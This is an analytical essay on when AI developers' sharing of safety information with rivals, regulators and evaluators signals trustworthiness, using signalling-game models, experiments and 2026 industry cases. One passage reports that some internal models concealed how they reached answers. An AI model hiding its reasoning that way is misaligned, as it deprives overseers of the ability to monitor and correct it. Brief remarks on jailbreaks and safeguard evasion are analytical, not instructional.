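# Sharing safety information as a costly signal of trust among AI developers and regulators

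## What counts as sharing safety information, and when is it a signal of trust?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know things about those models that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as which dangerous tasks a model can perform and where its safeguards fail. Such evidence is safety information. Sharing it with a competitor, a government or an outside tester may help the recipient prevent harm, but the developer may lose by doing so. Economists, biologists and scholars of international relations have all asked when bearing such a loss shows that someone deserves trust.

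On the night of 6 August 2026, after tests of its unreleased model Astra showed marked advances in coding and hacking, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" cyber capability as defined in its own safety policy. It told the public the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company would also expand its safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

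Publication was one of several options. Four months earlier Anthropic, a rival developer, was worried about the hacking skill of its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave a chosen group of firms access to it for defensive security work. The group included Google, which competes with Anthropic in training frontier models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also briefed senior US officials before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Both companies gave others something they could act on, but it is harder to judge whether this showed that either company was trustworthy.

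### What there is to share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its information-sharing agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) has a longer list that includes test results, incidents and safeguards. Giving access to the model should also count, because the receiver can then run tests that no document covers.

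| Information | What it covers | What the developer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak (an input that gets round them) | Attackers can use the flaw until someone fixes it |
| Threats | Who is trying to steal or manipulate models, and by what means | Often little, apart from admitting that it was a target |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, to hack, or to act without human direction | Rivals learn what is achievable, and governments may restrict the model |
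| Evaluation results | Findings of safety tests, by staff or by outsiders | The results show how strong the model is and where the testing was thin |
| Incidents and near misses | Events that caused harm or could have done | Reputation, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring, security rules, and cases where they failed | An attacker learns what to evade |
| Model access | Use of the model, sometimes before release | The receiver may misuse the capability or study it for commercial ends |

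These categories overlap. A new technique for aligning a model (making it behave as its developer intends) is both a safeguard and an advance in capability, and Kolt and colleagues admit that they cannot say whether developers should share it with rivals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes general training methods, which reveal little, from details of a particular filter or monitoring system, which can help an attacker get past it. The paper adds that developers may also stay silent because the evidence would show weak practice inside the company. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is protecting its safeguards or hiding that it has none.

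The Forum's brief also distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, usually in several directions, of findings that may prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body after an event that meets a set definition, and a law or order usually requires it. Incident response is the work of containing and recovering from an incident in real time, done mostly by the developer's own staff.

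If the law requires a report and the authority would notice a missing one, a developer that would rather hide an incident files the same report as one that would have volunteered it. A developer can legally keep quiet about a near miss that falls below the reporting threshold, so disclosing one reveals more about its willingness to share. OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), and how informative that disclosure is depends on what the company could have withheld. The Forum worries that firms will tell their peers about fewer problems if doing so triggers a formal report.

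### Learning about the danger and learning about the sender

A receiver of safety information can learn a fact that helps it act safely, something about the party that shared the information, or both.

Suppose a developer finds a phrase that makes its model ignore its safeguards, and describes it to its rivals through a channel that removes names. The rivals can immediately test their own models, but they have no reason to trust the sender more because they don't know who it is. At most, they learn that someone in the group is willing to share. Kolt and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of anonymous reporting to protect developers' reputations, but they would let qualified government bodies see the names, so a regulator would learn about both the flaw and the sender.

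Now suppose the developer signs its name, and its rivals had found and fixed the same flaw months before. They learn nothing about jailbreaks, but they do learn that the developer was willing to tell them about a weakness in its own product without knowing that they already knew about it.

Leaks reveal safety information that the developer did not choose to share, so they are no evidence that the developer is open. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm among staff at the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. IBTimes UK's summary of the article, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, said that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers. A regulator could still act on that information.

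The two purposes can also call for different designs of a sharing system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends speed and usefulness over completeness, which is sensible for a warning but makes the sender harder to judge. A developer can send prompt, useful warnings about attacks by outsiders and leave out its own failures.

### Type, trust and cost

Game theorists use signalling games to model what actions reveal about the people who take them. In the standard version, described in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a sender knows its own type and chooses a message. A receiver sees the message but not the type, then decides what to do. For AI developers, a party's type is what it would do if others trusted it. A trustworthy developer would use a rival's openness to make models safer, while an untrustworthy one would use it to get ahead.

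Trust is the probability one party assigns to the other preferring mutual cooperation to exploiting it. This definition comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses it in laboratory tests of his theory. Wheeler (2008) objects that trust is different from predicting people's self-interest. Following the philosopher Martin Hollis, he holds that trusting people means expecting them to do what is right even when they could gain by cheating. The objection has some force for companies whose incentives may shift with the next funding round. Still, a regulator deciding what to permit next month needs a forecast, and evidence can raise or lower a probability.

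Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. In its safety framework, one developer said it would "aim to" share relevant information with governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk, and that it "may" inform others. A developer that intended to tell no one could have written the same sentences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this commitment at 50 per cent and recommended more precision. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent unless those who make them reliably act on them.

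A costly signal is an action that a trustworthy party is more willing to take than an untrustworthy one, because its cost or risk differs between them. Expense alone does not make an action a signal. If a good reputation is worth 10 to any developer, and opening its internal records to an outsider costs 6 in staff time and legal fees, every developer will open its records, whether or not it is trustworthy. Observers then learn nothing about which developers to trust, because both types act alike. This is called a pooling outcome. If the cost rises to 12 for everyone, no developer opens its records, and observers still learn nothing.

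Suppose instead that the untrustworthy developer's records contain proof of broken promises, so that opening them would cost it 14, while the trustworthy developer's cost is still 6. Only the trustworthy developer then opens its records. This is a separating outcome, in which the two types act differently and so reveal which type they are. Only the untrustworthy developer's cost has changed from the first case.

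The reward has to lie between the two costs, as in the economist Michael Spence's model of job-market signalling. This condition does not guarantee separation, because *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) notes that a pooling outcome can also survive under it. If observers infer nothing from open records, no developer gains by opening them. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, put the requirement in terms of risk, saying that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy players will.

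Policy writers sometimes define a costly signal differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. A public promise to let outsiders test a model would qualify. The two definitions often cover the same acts, because only a developer that means to break its promise expects a loss. They can differ on what CSET calls sunk costs, such as a large investment in testing facilities, which a rich developer of either type could afford.

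A good deal of real disclosure looks like pooling, where trustworthy and untrustworthy companies act the same way. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, at an event in Washington in April 2026 as part of its briefings for officials. The officials may well have learned something useful, but any company with a product to sell would want that meeting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September. Because all six signed, their signatures do not show whether they differ in what they would do when trusted.

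The Astra announcement is a more mixed signal. Customers who hear that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also learn that it is very capable, and a careless developer would welcome that. A pause in internal work is less attractive to a careless developer, because it suffers the delay and puts little value on the reduced danger. But outsiders would need to confirm that the pause took place, which calls for verifiable disclosure, meaning evidence that the receiver can check.

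A costly act may also reveal the helper's stake in the recipient's welfare, which is narrower than good character. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, modelled costly help as an honest signal of that stake. A developer might warn a rival about a flaw because a disaster at the rival would bring harsh regulation on both. The rival can rely on such warnings while that shared interest lasts, but perhaps not afterwards.

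### How the receiver changes the problem

A rival may exploit what it learns. Kolt and colleagues rank the loss of commercial secrets first among developers' worries, and propose that an incident report to competitors describe the hazardous use but omit the model's design, training methods and data. Only developers that contribute information would receive any. The Forum's agreement restricts recipients to listed safety and security uses. To count as shared with a rival, information also has to go beyond what is disclosed publicly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) applied this standard when it assessed promises that companies made in 2023.

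A regulator may punish a developer, using its honest account of a failure as evidence against it. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results may discourage rigorous testing. They suggest a safe harbour, a legal promise that information shared in a set way will not count against the party that shared it. This would make disclosure safer for developers of both types, so it should bring in more information. But each disclosure may then be weaker evidence about the developer that made it, a drawback that supporters of safe harbours seldom mention.

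Governments may also want the capability for themselves. Defense One (2026) reported that Mythos prompted discussion in the US intelligence community about how such tools might help friendly and hostile forces. Anthropic had particular reason for caution, because the same government had tried to declare it a supply-chain risk after it refused to change a Pentagon contract. Its co-founder Jack Clark still maintained that "the government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026). Briefing an adversary in a legal dispute looks riskier than briefing a friend, which supports reading the briefing as a signal of trust. But a company in such a dispute also has a strong reason to make itself useful to the other side.

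An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. It can't fine the developer and doesn't sell a competing model, but it can leak what it learns. It can also fall under the developer's influence, particularly if it depends on the developer for access or money. The danger is greater with an embedded evaluator, which has continuing access to internal models, records and staff. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators with employee-like access in September 2026. An untrustworthy developer would admit an evaluator it expected to control, so the invitation is a signal of trust only if the evaluator is free to report what it finds. The same doubt applies to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning without government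 oversight, described in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Publication reaches all of these receivers at once, along with attackers, and the developer cannot limit how any of them uses the information. The trade-off between transparency and security is sharpest here, because the access that would prove a developer's compliance also reveals secrets that a rival can exploit. A detailed account of a failed safeguard might reassure a regulator but also show a criminal where to look for weaknesses.

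## Why can a risky disclosure show that the discloser is trustworthy?

The formal theory of costly signals began with hiring. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model, education doesn't make workers more productive, but employers can still learn from a degree because studying is easier for able workers. In 1976 Spence described another signal, the contingent contract, in which the seller agrees in advance what will happen once the buyer sees the product's quality. A warranty is one example, since a firm that makes reliable goods expects few claims. The political scientist James Fearon applied both ideas to threats between states in 1997. A state "sinks costs" when it does something expensive now that doesn't change how attractive fighting would be later. It "ties its hands" when it does something that will hurt it only if a challenger appears and it backs down. *Four Costly Signaling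 Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces this line from Spence to Fearon.

A developer that tells a rival about a weakness in its own safeguards is trying to convince the rival that it will not take advantage of the rival. This is nearly the opposite of what Fearon's states want, which is for others to believe that they will fight. Scholars of international relations call the developer's aim reassurance, and Kydd's model is the standard account of it. That model can also be used to work out how much a party should reveal at first to someone it does not yet trust.

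### Two exchanges between rivals

Take two frontier developers that each hold evidence about dangerous flaws in their models. Each decides whether to send its evidence to the other, without knowing what the other will do. Then they face the same decision over a second body of evidence, and by that time each has seen how the other behaved. Kydd wrote about states that cooperate or defect. His game keeps its form if cooperating means sharing sensitive safety information, and defecting means holding back one's own evidence and exploiting whatever arrives. Yoder and Haynes print these payoffs for it:

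| What happens | A trustworthy developer gets | An untrustworthy developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2 | 1 |
| It withholds and the other shares | 1 | 2 |
| It shares and the other withholds | −1 | −1 |
| Both withhold | 0 | 0 |

A developer that shares and receives nothing loses 1 whether or not it is trustworthy, because a rival can do the same damage with the evidence in either case. This risk alone therefore can't distinguish the two types. But when a partner shares, a trustworthy developer gets 2 for sharing in return and 1 for keeping quiet, while these payoffs are reversed for an untrustworthy developer. Only the untrustworthy developer gives something up by sharing with a willing partner. Yoder and Haynes call this an opportunity cost, and it makes it possible to tell the types apart.

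In a single exchange, fear could stop two trustworthy developers from sharing. Let *t* be the probability that each assigns to the other being trustworthy. An untrustworthy partner always withholds. Even if a trustworthy developer expects every trustworthy partner to share, its expected payoff from sharing is only 2*t* − (1 − *t*), compared with *t* from withholding. Sharing is better only when *t* is above one half. Below that, both developers withhold their evidence, even though they would have liked to share it. This is the security dilemma, which scholars use to explain arms races between states that would prefer to avoid them.

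### How large the first disclosure must be

An earlier exchange can raise trust if its stakes are the right size. The payoffs in this first exchange are those in the table multiplied by *a*, which represents its stakes. The second exchange uses the table's payoffs unchanged, so when *a* is 0.5, the first exchange matters half as much as the second. In a separating outcome, trustworthy developers share in the first exchange and untrustworthy ones withhold. A trustworthy developer then shares in the second exchange only if both shared in the first. The derivation below is calculated from the table's payoffs, not taken from Kydd or from Yoder and Haynes, and applies when *t* is below one half.

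Start with an untrustworthy developer that is thinking of sharing in the first exchange to win its partner's confidence. If its partner shares, it gets *a* instead of the 2*a* it could have had by withholding. If its partner withholds, it gets −*a* instead of 0. The pretence therefore costs it *a* whatever its partner does. In return it can exploit a trustworthy partner in the second exchange and collect 2, which happens with probability *t*. Pretending does not pay if

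*a* ≥ 2*t*.

A trustworthy developer has a different calculation. If its partner is also trustworthy, sharing brings 2*a* instead of *a* in the first exchange and opens the way to another 2 in the second, a total gain of *a* + 2. If its partner is untrustworthy, sharing loses it *a*. It will share if *t*(*a* + 2) ≥ (1 − *t*)*a*, which rearranges to

*a* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

With trust at 0.3, a developer's choice to share or withhold shows its partner whether it is trustworthy only if the stakes of the first exchange are between 0.6 and 1.5. If the stakes are 1, for example, a trustworthy developer shares because it expects 0.5 from sharing and 0.3 from withholding. An untrustworthy developer withholds because it expects 0.2 from sharing and 0.6 from withholding.

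If the stakes shrank to 0.4 and developers still took sharing as proof of trustworthiness, an untrustworthy developer would expect 0.44 from sharing and only 0.24 from withholding. It would therefore share too, and sharing would prove nothing. A developer that tells a rival about a jailbreak already circulating online is in roughly this position, because a company that meant to exploit the rival later would readily do the same. In Kydd's model, when trust is low and the stakes are small, the untrustworthy type shares some of the time, so disclosure is only weak evidence of trustworthiness.

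At stakes of 2, sharing is too risky even for a trustworthy developer, which expects 0.4 from sharing and 0.6 from withholding. A full account of an unreleased model's hacking ability, including the cases in which its safeguards failed, might convince any rival that its developer is trustworthy, but a developer with so little trust in the rival would never send it.

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest stakes that separate the types | Largest stakes that separate the types |
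|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Offensive realists, who hold that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and must plan for the worst, doubt that such a window exists in practice. In their view, a gesture that is safe enough for a well-meaning state to risk is also safe enough for a hostile one to fake. Kydd replied that the window always exists, and that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" (quoted in Yoder and Haynes). The formulas support his claim, because as long as there is some trust, 2*t* divided by a number smaller than 1 is always more than 2*t*.

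But the window becomes very narrow when trust is low. Its width is 4*t*² / (1 − 2*t*), so halving a low level of trust cuts the width to less than a quarter. At a trust of 0.1, the developers have to pick stakes between 0.20 and 0.25. If trust is really 0.13, the minimum is 0.26, and any disclosure in that range is too small to prove anything. No company can measure its rival's trust, or the stakes of a disclosure, that precisely.

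Choosing the right size of disclosure does not guarantee an exchange either. If each developer expects the other to withhold in both rounds, withholding is the best response for both, whatever the level of trust or the stakes. Yoder and Haynes set this outcome aside because they think it unrealistic that sufficiently trusting players would settle on it. That is reasonable for laboratory participants who know the rules of the game, but two companies' legal departments could easily settle on withholding.

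The model also assumes that both parties have something to reveal. A regulator has no AI models of its own to expose, so it would have to cooperate in another way, such as by not punishing the developer for what it learns.

### Sharing only with those who share

Many proposals for exchanging safety information reward companies that disclose information by giving them information in return, as the contributors-only rule of Kolt and colleagues does. This discourages companies from taking without giving. However, *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024), by Kyle Haynes and Brandon Yoder, who tested Kydd's model, found that when a receiver strictly returns cooperation for cooperation, a hostile party has a strong reason to behave well for the time being, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of good intentions.

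An untrustworthy developer with the payoffs above faces three exchanges of equal size with a partner that shares first and then copies the developer's last move. If the developer withholds every time, it gets 2 from the first exchange and nothing from the other two. If it shares twice and withholds in the last exchange, it gets 1 + 1 + 2, or 4. So it will act exactly like a trustworthy developer until the last exchange. If the partner shared every time, the developer would withhold every time and get 6. This would reveal at once that it was untrustworthy, but the partner would lose 1 in every exchange for as long as it kept sharing.

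Haynes and Yoder conclude that a receiver who is unsure about the other side often has to choose between getting cooperation now and learning whom it is dealing with. They use British foreign policy before the First World War as an example. For AI safety, getting cooperation now may well be the better option. A contributors-only rule could bring in warnings that companies would otherwise withhold, and an accurate warning is equally useful whether or not the company that sends it is trustworthy. But a regulator should be careful about using a company's good record in such a scheme to predict what it would do once the rewards stopped.

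### How people play the game

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in 18 sessions. Each session repeated the two-round game 24 to 43 times with new random pairs, for 8,046 observations in total. A computer assigned each player a type. Players knew their own type but only the odds for their partner's, which were one third, one half or two thirds. First-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2.

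After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and stated how confident they were, earning 50 cents for a correct guess. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents if both defected and nothing for cooperating with a defector. These are the payoffs in the table above on a different scale.

The results were in the direction Kydd's model predicts. At stakes of 0.2, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so partners learned little from a cooperative move. At stakes of 2, they made nearly 85 per cent. Players' confidence in a cooperative partner also increased more when the stakes had been higher. But trustworthy players became more cautious as the stakes rose, and many would not risk the largest stakes. Pairs of trustworthy players therefore cooperated most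 often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had chosen settings that favoured cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every such pair should have cooperated in the second round. With all levels of trust pooled, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent. It reached 54 per cent when the odds of a trustworthy partner were most favourable. When those odds were one third, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate, even at stakes between 0.4 and 1.

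Yoder and Haynes take the last result as evidence against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust is no obstacle. They add that it does not refute his logic, since the range of workable stakes shrinks as trust falls, as the narrow windows in the worked example also show. Part of the shortfall came from pessimism. Trustworthy players defected in the first round 43.4 per cent of the time in conditions where cooperating was the rational choice, given how others actually played. This cost them money. At high trust and stakes of 0.6, cooperating in the first round was worth 91 cents on average, and defecting was worth 65. In conditions where cooperation should have revealed a partner's type, those who defected guessed that type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

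Students playing for cents are a weak guide to how often companies would cooperate. Yoder and Haynes suggest that experienced policymakers might come closer to the model's predictions. But the players knew the exact stakes and the exact odds of meeting a trustworthy partner, an advantage no developer has. At the same time, they could not talk to each other or check evidence, as companies sometimes can. The direction of the effects probably generalizes better than their size. If so, a first disclosure between companies that deeply distrust each other will often fail even when both mean well.

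### Gorbachev's concessions

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, many American officials believed that Moscow routinely broke its arms agreements. Kydd applies his model to Gorbachev's efforts to change their minds, and in later work he identified the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as the first important costly signal. Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Brookings (2016), they destroyed 2,692 missiles over roughly the next three years.

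The treaty fits the middle of Kydd's range. A Soviet government that hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have wanted to keep these missiles, but one that wanted only security could give them up safely because it kept its long-range missiles. The Soviet government then made more concessions, including withdrawing from Afghanistan and announcing large cuts to its conventional forces in Europe.

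It is less clear that these steps produced trust. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on American–Soviet relations from 1985 to 1990, examines the same concessions and considers whether leaders on each side became confident of the other's good intentions. Wheeler, Baker and Considine, in *Trust or verification?*, study the INF Treaty as a case in which leaders accepted vulnerability that inspections could reduce but hardly remove. American opinion had also begun to shift before the treaty was signed. Gorbachev had freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and relaxed censorship. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's most severe sceptics. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later goodwill came from giving up missiles.

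*Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances, argues that cost cannot explain why they believed some signals and dismissed others. It argues that they look at whether the adversary's leaders have put their own political position at risk by giving up some control over domestic politics. Roughly similarly, a chief executive risks little personally by spending shareholders' money on a safety report, but much more by letting an outside evaluator publish whatever it finds, including evidence that the executive misled the board.

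### Four kinds of cost

The timing of a loss matters, as well as who bears it. Quek sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and whether their size depends on the sender keeping its word. Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands are two of the four combinations, and Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs. Building a base for nuclear weapons in an allied country is a sunk cost, and maintaining it each year is an installment cost.

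The sender incurs reducible costs early and recovers them, at least in part, by following through. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy planned fallout shelters. They would have done little for American soldiers in the crisis, but they would have made a war less harmful to Americans, which made his threat to fight easier to believe.

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET study of how governments and companies can reveal their intentions, applies the four kinds of cost to AI. For each kind, the table gives one of the study's examples, then an example of disclosure. The sunk-cost disclosure comes from the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, which describes the 244-page system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A system card is a developer's public account of a model's abilities, risks and test results. The other disclosures are hypothetical.

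| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example | Example of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | Anthropic prepares and publishes a long system card |
| Tied-hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | A developer promises to publish every report by its outside testers |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | A developer hosts an embedded evaluator for several years |
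| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | A developer builds record systems that make each later inspection cheaper |

Like other sunk costs, the work that went into Anthropic's system card is a weak signal of trustworthiness, because a rich developer could have paid for it whether or not it was trustworthy. The promise to publish every report seems to be a better signal if outsiders would notice a missing report, because then only a developer that breaks the promise risks lawsuits and embarrassment.

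An embedded evaluator is a heavier burden for a company with more to hide. But the company may be able to end the arrangement early, and observers will take that into account from the start. Quek points out that some installment costs must be backed by tying hands, which means making a commitment that is hard to back out of. A contract that penalizes early exit would do this. A developer recovers what it spends on record systems only if it later allows inspections, so a company that planned to refuse them would have little reason to build such systems.

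Quek then tested which costs people find convincing, in four experiments with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Every participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost and, within it, to a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version X had already paid and could not recover the money. In the reducible version X would get the full amount back if it carried out its threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average scores:

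| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost raised credibility only when the cost was reducible, in which case the gain was 0.93 points (p < 0.001). For the other kinds of cost, a low-cost signal scored slightly lower than one with no cost, though the differences could be due to chance. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may show that the sender lacks the resolve for a bigger one. A developer that publishes two harmless incident reports to appear open might get the same reaction.

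High costs had larger effects. Compared with a free signal, high sunk costs added 0.85 points (p < 0.001) and high tied-hands costs added 0.46 (p = 0.035). High installment costs added 0.35, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Quek's summary is that every kind of cost can improve credibility when it is high, but for installment costs this rests on the comparison with low costs (p = 0.040), not with a free signal. Quek also claims in the 2020 manuscript that only reducible costs work at low levels, but the abstract of the published version, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), omits the word "only".

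In the zero-cost column, all four experiments describe the same situation, in which X bears no cost whatever it does, yet the average scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the difference that the size of the cost made within any experiment except the one on reducible costs. Participants were evidently reacting to the wording as well as to the size of the cost.

The success of reducible costs can also be explained without reference to type. Country X would get its money back by going to war, so it had more reason to fight whether or not it was resolute. A refundable deposit could make a developer's promise more dependable in the same way. That should be enough for a regulator that only wants the incident report, but the regulator would still know little about how the developer behaves when there is no deposit to recover. Quek also asked about threats between imaginary countries,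 so it is unclear whether people judge offers of openness by the same standards.

### What else the developer is doing

Observers seldom judge a disclosure in isolation. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers interested in the model's risks thought well of it. But in a case study in *Decoding Intentions*, CSET judged that the card did less to show OpenAI's wider commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI presumably saw no need for similar testing and publication for ChatGPT at the time, because it ran on an older model that customers were already using widely, but its launch appeared to set off a hurried race among competitors.

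Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a product of similar ability. CSET classifies this delay as an installment cost, and Anthropic did give up business while it waited. But outsiders could recognise the restraint only if they knew that Claude had been ready, and Anthropic was best placed to tell them.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that the choice of channel matters as well as the choice to reveal. For a company, the channel can determine whether a disclosure is costly at all. A press release about a dangerous capability also advertises the model, as the Astra announcement did. A developer that privately warns a rival instead gives up that publicity, so the rival has better grounds for trusting it.

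Rosenstock suggests asking how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how its meaning changes once people respond to the rewards for sending it. Both are problems for system cards. A developer chooses what goes into its own card and can leave out tests that went badly. If officials and investors come to treat a long card as a mark of responsibility, careless developers will write long ones too, and readers will learn nothing from the length.

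## Does disclosure need to be costly if the evidence can be checked?

In Kydd's model, a rival learns about a developer from its willingness to take a risk. A second theory of disclosure does not rely on risk. It assumes that the receiver can check whatever the developer shows, so the developer can withhold some or all of its information but cannot lie. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, every seller who can prove the quality of its goods will do so even if no law requires it, including sellers whose goods are poor.

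### How disclosure spreads

Suppose four developers have each tested how safe their model is, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and their scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. A regulator knows the scores but not which developer has which, and it gives a developer more freedom the higher it expects that developer's score to be. If nobody publishes, the regulator expects 0.5 from everyone. The developers with 0.9 and 0.6 would get more freedom by publishing, so they do. The two that stay silent average 0.25, so the regulator lowers its estimate for each of them to that. Now the developer with 0.4 also gains by publishing. Only the developer with 0.1 is left, and the regulator can work out its score from its silence.

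Economists call this unravelling. In the lecture slides *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, Jiang (2023) explains Grossman's version, in which quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Buyers first estimate a silent firm's quality at one half, so firms above that disclose, and the estimate falls to a quarter, then an eighth, and so on until everyone has disclosed. Milgrom reaches the same result in one step. If buyers valued silence at anything above the worst possible quality, every seller with better goods than that would disclose, and those still silent would be worse than buyers had assumed. Buyers must therefore assume that a silent seller has the worst possible quality.

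A selfish developer with a score of 0.4 publishes for the same reason as a public-spirited one. The regulator therefore learns how safe each model is, but nothing about what its developer would do if trusted.

The result also depends on two conditions. Disclosure must cost nothing, and the regulator must know that every developer has evidence to show.

### Two reasons to stay silent

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia examined the first condition by asking what happens when every firm that discloses bears a proprietary cost, the accounting term for the harm to a firm when its disclosure helps competitors. He assumed a bell-shaped distribution of quality, but the arithmetic is simpler if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

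Let disclosure cost any developer *c*, in the same units as the regulator's estimate. A developer with score *s* gets *s* − *c* if it publishes. If all developers below some threshold *x* stay silent, the regulator expects *x*/2 from a silent one. A developer exactly at the threshold must find the two choices equally good, so

*x* − *c* = *x*/2, and therefore *x* = 2*c*.

When publishing costs 0.1, the worst fifth of developers stay silent, and the regulator assumes each of them has a score of 0.1. A developer with a score of 0.18 prefers this to publishing, which would leave it with 0.08. A developer with a score of 0.02 gets much more credit than it deserves. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody publishes.

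Jiang shows that the threshold also rises with the cost in Verrecchia's original version, which is why accounting researchers have looked for evidence that firms disclose less where competition is stronger. Christina Zhu, in slides on the same paper, adds that the cost may fall over time, which could explain why some firms report late. A developer that found a flaw in its safeguards would fit this pattern if it published only after fixing the flaw, when attackers could no longer use the information.

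Ronald Dye relaxed the second condition in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the idea in 1988. Disclosure is free again, but now a share *q* of developers have no evidence, perhaps because they never ran the test. The regulator can't distinguish them from developers that are hiding a bad result. Suppose informed developers stay silent below a threshold *y*. The silent group then contains the share *q* with no evidence, whose average score is 1/2, and a share (1 − *q*)*y* with bad results, whose average is *y*/2. At the threshold, publishing *y* must be worth exactly as much as joining this group:

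*y* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*y*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*y*].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives *q*(½ − *y*) = (1 − *q*)*y*²/2. The positive solution is

*y* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

| Share of developers with no evidence | Informed developers stay silent if they score below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.41 |

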